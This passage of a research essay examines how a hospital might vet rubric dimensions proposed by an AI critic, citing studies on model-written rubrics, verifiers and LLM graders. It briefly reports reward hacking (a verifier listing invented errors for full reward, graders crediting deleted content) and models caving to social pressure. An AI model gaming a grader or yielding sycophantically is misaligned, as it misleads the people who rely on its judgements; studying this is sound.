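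| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined and filtered | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the question alone were worse than no rubric in every case. Adding sample answers helped a lot, but the resulting rubrics beat having no rubric in only one column. In the last row, the procedure split broad criteria into narrower ones, removed duplicates, removed criteria that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and gave overlapping criteria less weight. Together, these steps helped considerably, but the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing bad criteria. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are old, and newer models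 may write better rubrics.

*RubricBench* (2026) checked directly for unnecessary criteria and gave the lowest necessity rating to 17.9 per cent of model-written criteria, compared with 10.1 per cent of human-written ones.

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested whether meeting model-written criteria improves an answer by experts' standards. Three other models wrote rubrics for 105 medical questions, and GPT-5.6-Terra edited its own answers to meet every rubric criterion with as few changes as possible. The researchers then counted how many expert criteria the original answers had failed but the edited answers met.

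The net gain was 11 per cent of those failed expert criteria with rubrics by Claude Opus 5, and wasn't significantly above zero with rubrics by the other two models. When Skalnes and colleagues instead edited the answers for one criterion at a time, the edits produced no gain on the expert rubric for 82 to 87 per cent of the criteria that the original answers had failed. The failed criteria are the ones that matter for training, since a model has nothing to gain from criteria it already meets.

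Most of those criteria aren't necessarily spurious, because the expert rubrics could have left out genuine considerations. Edits made to satisfy the experts also barely raised scores on the model-written rubrics, so each set may have had valid criteria that the other lacked. The models also wrote their rubrics without seeing an answer, whereas the hospital's critic reads the letter. Still, the experiment suggests a model could do a lot to meet a list of plausible criteria and barely improve by the experts' standards.

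### Why many spurious criteria do little harm

Some spurious criteria have no effect because every output meets them. *RuACT* (2026) reports that the share of newly written criteria that were already fully satisfied rose from 43 to 54 per cent during training. Criteria that no output meets also have no effect, at least until the model finds a way to meet them. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, removed 34.9 per cent of its 12,920 model-written criteria because every output met them, no output met them, their verdicts were inconsistent, or they were contrary to overall quality. Only the inconsistent criteria and those contrary to overall quality would be likely to mislead training.

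Unchecked criteria can also be useful overall. OnlineRubrics improved results even though no person approved its new criteria, which suggests the good ones outweighed the bad. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics with a broad range of criteria worked better than those with only the essential ones. A hospital that accepted only criteria it was sure of might lose this benefit.

### Which error is worse?

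If each dimension is scored from 0 to 1 and the hospital sends the top-scoring letter, we can limit the cost of either error. Suppose the objective is right except for a spurious dimension $s$ with weight $v$. If the top-scoring letter is $y$ and the letter people would value most is $y^*$, then $U(y)+v\,s(y)\ge U(y^*)+v\,s(y^*)$, so

$$U(y^*)-U(y)\;\le\;v\,\bigl(s(y)-s(y^*)\bigr)\;\le\;v$$

The loss from including the spurious dimension is therefore at most its weight. By the same argument, the loss from leaving out a genuine dimension is at most the weight that people give it.

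The hospital chooses the first weight but not the second. If patients give tact a weight of 0.2, leaving it out could cause a loss of up to 0.2. In the earlier example the loss was about 0.13, because the blunt letter beat the gentle one. Adding a doubtful dimension with a weight of 0.05 could cause a loss of no more than 0.05. So if a doubtful dimension might matter a lot to patients, adding it with a small weight is usually better than leaving it out.

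Omission is especially dangerous when the missing quality can fall without limit, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, or when the other dimensions can't substitute for it. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time when its reward network received every relevant feature as input. When some were missing, the robot succeeded only 4.0 per cent of the time, bringing the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilling the food.

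A spurious dimension is worse when it has a large weight, is easy to satisfy and uses up space that genuine dimensions need. Small ones can also add up if the hospital keeps accepting a critic's suggestions. Ten spurious dimensions with a weight of 0.05 each could cause a loss of up to 0.5, more than leaving out tact would.

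## How can a proposed dimension be tested, and what must people still do?

The hospital can't safely accept or refuse everything its critic suggests, so it needs a way to sort the suggestions. Four tests can help:

- **Truth check:** a second model confirms that the objection is true of the letter.
- **Verdict test:** among new letters, the flaw is more common in those that reviewers reject than in those they accept.
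- **Repair test:** fixing only that flaw changes the reviewer's verdict.
- **Endorsement test:** people who see the objection agree with it.

The truth check needs very little human work, while the endorsement test is done entirely by people. None of the four tests is enough alone. The critic's most valuable finds are flaws that reviewers overlooked. These usually fail both the verdict test and the repair test, so they depend on the endorsement test.

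### Checking that the objection is true

In the truth check, a second model receives the letter and one objection, finds the relevant passage and reports whether the objection holds. To refute the objection that the appointment date is missing, the model only has to find the date in the second paragraph.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this for mathematics. They had first trained a verifier to list the errors in a proof and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it for coming close to an expert's score. So the verifier could get the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and listing errors that didn't exist.

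To close it, experts graded the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades. The meta-verifier judges whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ checks the layout of the answer, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures closeness to the expert's score and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier itself gave those grades, so the verifier may partly have learned what the meta-verifier lets through.

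The meta-verifier gives an analysis 0 if all the errors it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If an analysis reports no errors, the meta-verifier is instructed to treat it as reasonable, even if the proof has an obvious mistake. Meta-verification therefore improves precision but not recall. In DeepSeek's training, the incentive to find errors came from the reward for the right score.

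Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing a reported error is easier than finding one, and they used this idea to label new proofs automatically. The verifier wrote many analyses of each proof. The team then ran several meta-verifications on each analysis that reported a problem and took a vote on whether it was valid. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed the vote, the proof got that score. If no reported problem passed, the proof got full marks. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the team reports that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

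The hospital could save a similar amount of checking, but only on questions of fact. DeepSeek had written rules for telling minor errors from fatal ones. The hospital has no such rules for letters, and the complaint about "commence" passes the truth check because the word does appear in the letter. The second model should also come from a different family than the critic, since a model may accept its own mistakes.

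### Predicting verdicts on new letters

For the verdict test, suppose the hospital collects 200 new letters that all scored highly, of which reviewers rejected 100 and accepted 100. The critic reviews all of them without knowing the verdicts. Thirty of the rejected letters and five of the accepted ones give a grave diagnosis with no preparation, and the critic names this flaw 60 per cent of the time. It also complains about formal verbs in 40 letters from each group. (All these numbers are invented.)

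| Objection | Mentions in rejected letters | Mentions in accepted letters | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 18 | 3 | 21 | 6 to 1 |
| Formal verbs | 40 | 40 | 80 | 1 to 1 |

The verbs rank first by number of mentions (80 to 21) and by rejected letters alone (40 to 18), but the ratios give the opposite order.

The critic missed 40 per cent of the blunt letters, but it missed the same share in both groups, so the ratio isn't distorted and the flaw itself is also six times as common in the rejected letters. To keep the miss rates equal, the critic mustn't be shown the verdicts. If it searched the rejected letters more thoroughly, it might criticise the verbs in 60 of those and 20 of the others, which would give a nitpick a fairly high ratio of 3 to 1.

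Both groups also have to consist of letters that score high on the hospital's objective. If the hospital compared rejected letters with accepted ones in general, it would mostly rediscover accuracy and completeness, which the objective already measures.

With so few mentions, the ratio of 6 is imprecise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 20. If preparation were unrelated to the verdicts, a split at least this uneven would occur a little less than once in a thousand tries. But a critic can propose many dimensions, and some will pass this test by luck. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of candidates. Preparation would then pass as one of 50 candidates but not as one of 100.

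*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies this correction in a related check. GPT-5.1 reads five pairs of answers that differ strongly on an automatically discovered feature and describes the difference. GPT-5-mini then applies the description to 100 other pairs to test whether it picks out the same feature. The check uses no human verdicts, so it can't replace the verdict test. The hospital still needs a similar check, because a grader using its written criterion may look for a different problem from the one the critic complained about.

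A dimension can pass the verdict test without being something people want. Reference ranges would have passed in the earlier example, because the doctors who included them also prepared their patients. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) used linear regression to weight 50 automatically discovered features of answers. On one preference dataset, "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" got a weight of 0.217, more than "is longer and more detailed" at 0.170. Surprise may well correlate with something readers liked, but few developers would want to train a model to sound surprised.

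Overlapping dimensions are also a problem because their effects are hard to separate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 15,000 human comparisons to test 24 of the features that Claude 2 suggested might explain people's choices. Two of these were explicit and implicit agreement with the user, and their effects were so hard to separate that neither estimate was reliable alone. The hospital would have the same difficulty with "prepares the reader" and "is gentle".

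Adding the dimension and checking whether the objective then predicts verdicts more accurately overall is an insensitive test. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that reversing 10 per cent of the preference labels used to train a reward model reduced its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. A bad dimension could probably pass this kind of test.

A more basic problem with the verdict test is that it misses flaws the reviewers didn't notice. Suppose ten of the rejected letters and ten of the accepted ones list two drugs that interact, but no reviewer knew about the interaction. The ratio would be 1 to 1, the same as for formal verbs, so the hospital would discard an objection that could save a patient's life. Such cases may be common, since CriticGPT found serious problems in many answers that annotators had called "flawless".

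The verdict test saves the hospital's reviewers the work of writing explanations, because it uses only the verdicts they already give. The hospital does have to keep the accepted letters as well as the rejected ones.

### Repairing one flaw

The repair test shows whether a flaw affects the verdict or only accompanies something that does. Suppose the hospital takes 40 rejected letters that the critic faulted for lack of preparation. In 20 of them, an editor adds a sentence of preparation and changes nothing else. In the other 20, the editor only replaces "commence" with "start". Reviewers who haven't seen the letters then judge them without knowing what the editor changed.

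If they accept 12 of the prepared letters and 2 of the others, the sentence of preparation probably changed the verdict on about half the letters. The comparison group matters because a new reviewer will accept some rejected letters regardless of the edit.

This test can miss a real flaw if a letter has two. Suppose a letter is blunt and also gives the wrong dose. Reviewers will still reject it if only one flaw is fixed, so neither will seem to matter. The hospital can avoid this problem by deleting the sentence of preparation from letters that reviewers accepted. Those letters presumably have no other decisive flaw, so if reviewers now reject them, the deletion is probably the reason.

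It is also hard to change only one thing. Adding a sentence to prepare the reader makes the letter longer, and a model editing it may improve other parts or remove the bluntness by leaving out the diagnosis. Someone should compare the two versions before reviewers see them.

The edited letters can also test the grader. Even if people care about preparation, that won't help if the grader gives points for it whether or not the letter shows any. *MetaRubric* describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marked the criterion as met.

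To see how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 answers that a grader had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the points in 82.0 per cent of the cases it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent. The graders usually did not notice that the required content was missing. Similarly, a letter might earn the hospital's points for tact by mentioning that the hospital cares about its patients.

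The repair test takes 40 extra verdicts and some editing per dimension, so the hospital would use it only for candidates that have passed the verdict test. It won't reveal a flaw that reviewers have overlooked. Reviewers who don't know that two drugs interact won't change their minds when an editor removes one of the drugs.

### Asking people whether they agree

The table shows how four objections would probably fare.

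| Objection | True? | Predicts verdicts? | Repair changes verdict? | Do informed people endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appointment date | No | – | – | – |
| "Commence" instead of "start" | Yes | No | No | Perhaps, if they don't think about it |
| No preparation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two drugs interact | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only the last column distinguishes the trivial objection about the verb from the one about the dangerous drugs. In the endorsement test, the hospital shows someone the letter and the objection and asks whether the objection is true, whether it matters, and whether it matters enough to accept a drawback, such as a longer letter. A pharmacist is the right person to ask about the drugs, and patients are probably the right people to ask about tact.

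The hospital can then test whether its reviewers' opinions affect their verdicts. It tells the reviewers about the drug interaction and gives them a fresh batch of letters. If they now reject the letters that list both drugs, the flaw passes the verdict test after all. If they say that plain verbs matter but still accept letters with "commence", their endorsement is weak evidence that they judge letters by their verbs.

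The risk is that people agree with whatever is put to them, as with the swapped choices in *Aligning to Illusions*. One annotator in that experiment picked a reasonable answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The experimenter then presented the other answer as the annotator's choice. The annotator praised it as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

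Comments on swapped answers were about as long as comments on real choices and took about as much time to write, so the hospital can't identify careless endorsements by how thorough they look. Using models as endorsers wouldn't obviously help. In a second experiment from the same paper, language models chose an answer and then faced explicit social pressure, and the median model gave up its choice in 91.4 per cent of trials.

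One safeguard is to have reviewers write down their reasons before they see the critique. If a reviewer has already written, "It breaks the news brutally", the critic can't have suggested that reason. *Aligning to Illusions* likewise recommends having people state their criteria before they choose. Explanations written in advance are still imperfect, as the evidence on people's knowledge of their own reasons shows, but they are independent of the critic. This safeguard can't confirm a flaw that reviewers overlooked, because nobody will have written it down.

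The hospital can also mix in objections that it knows to be false, such as a missing date in a letter that gives the date. Suppose a share $e$ of reviewers endorse the critic's objection and a share $f$ endorse the planted ones. If reviewers who don't really agree with the critic still say yes as often as they do to the planted objections, the share who really agree is

$$a=\frac{e-f}{1-f}$$

If 80 per cent endorse the objection and 50 per cent endorse the planted ones, about 60 per cent really agree with the objection. If only 55 per cent endorse it and the rate for planted objections, $f$, is still 50 per cent, the figure is 10 per cent. These estimates rest on a rough assumption, but a high $f$ is still a reason to distrust the endorsements.

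Planted false objections catch reviewers who don't check the letter, but not those who check it carefully and then agree with any sensible-sounding value. To detect the second group, the hospital could show half its reviewers the objection that a letter gives the diagnosis with too little preparation, and the other half the objection that the same letter takes too long to reach it. If most reviewers in both halves agree with the objection they saw, the hospital can learn very little from their endorsements.

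### Picking from a list of critiques

*ConstitutionMaker*, an early tool from Google (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023), shows both the appeal and the risk of asking for endorsements. It let people write rules for a chatbot by reacting to its replies. The user saw three possible replies and could praise, criticise or rewrite any of them. For praise and criticism, a language model suggested three reasons, and the user picked one or wrote their own. The tool then turned the reason into a rule and added it to the chatbot's instructions.

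Fourteen technology workers tried the tool and a plainer version in which they wrote the rules themselves. With the tool, they wrote more rules (6.8 per chatbot instead of 4.4) and reported much less mental effort (3.0 instead of 5.2 on a seven-point scale). The tool saved them the work of putting a vague reaction into words and then turning those words into a rule.

How often they used the model's reasons depended on whether they were praising or criticising.

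| Rules that came from | Picked from the model's reasons | Written by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 37 | 3 |
| Criticism | 8 | 20 |

When users disliked a reply, which is the case the hospital cares about, they usually found that the model hadn't offered their reason. The model is old and offered only three reasons at a time, so a current critic might do better. The high figure for praise isn't entirely reassuring, because people may be less careful about what they praise.

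One participant disliked a reply about pizzerias but had no concrete reason until he read the suggestions, which he said gave him "at least one of many potential reasons". The tool may have helped him recognise what already bothered him, or he may have adopted a new reason from it. The procedure couldn't show which happened, because he hadn't written anything down before reading the suggestions.

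Some rules were also too narrow. One participant liked that the chatbot asked about his circumstances before recommending a holiday, and picked a reason that mentioned his budget. The resulting rule was to ask about budgets, and the chatbot then asked about nothing else. Petridis and colleagues found that other participants wrote contradictory rules, such as one requiring at least ten recommendations and a later one requiring exactly one.

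### Stretching a few human critiques over many verdicts

A newer approach collects some human explanations and trains a model to extend them. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models on 60,000 pairs of answers. Of these, 12,000 pairs from *HelpSteer3* had human critiques, and the other 48,000 had only verdicts.

Two helper models take part in the training. One reads a pair of answers and lists the key points that a good critique of them should cover. It starts by imitating lists that a larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted from the human critiques. The other helper reads the reward model's critique and marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. If there are $m$, $u$ and $e$ of these respectively, the critique scores

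$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

Suppose the list for the blunt and gentle letters has four key points, and a critique matches two, omits one and gets one wrong. It scores 4/7, or about 0.57. If it had omitted the point it got wrong, it would have scored 4/6, or about 0.67, so an omission lowers the score less than a mistake does. But the formula covers only the points on the list, so a nitpick or a hallucinated flaw about anything else doesn't lower the score. Rationale consistency has the same weakness.

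The reward model receives a reward of 0 for picking the wrong winner and 1 plus a multiple of $q$ for picking the right one. If it picks the wrong winner in every attempt at a pair, it is given the key points and how one of its critiques did on them, but not the verdict, and it tries again. The training keeps the new attempt if it picks the right winner.

For the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, the helper that lists key points has no human text to learn from. It is rewarded when critiques that picked the right winner score higher against its list than critiques that picked the wrong one. Its key points for those pairs are therefore guesses, checked only against the verdicts.

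The table shows the results when Li and colleagues removed parts of the method, using Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Accuracy is the average percentage over seven benchmarks. The last column is the percentage of correct verdicts whose critique agreed too little with the human one.

| Version | Accuracy | Right verdict, unreliable critique |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3 | 17.1 |
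| No second attempts | 69.3 | 19.9 |
| No reward for matching key points | 68.2 | 25.8 |
| Key points used only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4 | 22.1 |
| Key-point helper frozen after imitating human critiques | 66.7 | 23.0 |

Training on verdicts alone gave an accuracy of 67.4 per cent. The version with the frozen helper did slightly worse than that, so what the helper had learned from one set of human critiques didn't carry over to other kinds of data unaided. It needed the verdicts on the new data to adapt. (Differences of less than a point may be noise.)

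The full version of the reward model also worked better for training. A small language model trained against it scored 87.1 per cent on an instruction-following test, up from 84.8 before training. The score fell to 83.7 when the model was trained against the verdict-only version.

Li and colleagues then varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 verdicts. Adding human critiques improved both the model's verdicts and its own critiques, and even a few thousand helped. But the helper that marks key points barely improved, which suggests that a model can already detect whether a critique covers a given point, and that human critiques are needed mainly to teach it which points matter.

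EnGRICH reduces the number of explanations reviewers must write by four-fifths, but they must still give every verdict. The evidence on its critiques is weaker than the evidence on its verdicts, because GPT-5.5 judged the critiques, using human critiques from the same dataset that supplied the training examples. The method also critiques only particular pairs, so the hospital would still have to turn those critiques into general criteria and test the criteria.

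### Revising criteria without people

*MetaRubric* goes further and involves no people once training starts. At intervals, a model reads some of the answers from training and rewords criteria that have turned out to be ambiguous. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". Each revision must raise agreement with a panel's reference judgements by more than 0.02 on 20 cases that the proposing model hasn't seen, and a separate review must find that it keeps the original requirement.

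These checks resemble the verdict test and the endorsement test, but the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, grades the training answers, proposes the revisions, reviews them and supplies the panel's judgements. Better agreement may therefore show only that the new wording suits GPT-5.4-mini. With 20 cases, a single case can move the average by as much as 0.05, so a revision could also pass by luck.

The results are mixed. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult set of medical conversations, a small Qwen model scored 13.0 with the full method and 10.6 with ordinary training and a fixed rubric. A variant of the training algorithm that didn't revise the rubric reached 13.3. Each figure comes from a single training run.

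When the researchers trained a new model on the finished rubric from the start, it scored 9.0, barely above the 8.8 it scored with no training. The revisions seem to have corrected whatever the earlier model was getting wrong when they were made, so they may not describe a good answer any better.

During training on the medical conversations, the procedure revised 4,727 of 10,448 criteria at least once, which would take people a long time to do by hand. But physicians wrote the original criteria, and the review rejects any revision that introduces a new requirement, so the procedure could not have added tact if the hospital's rubric had left it out.
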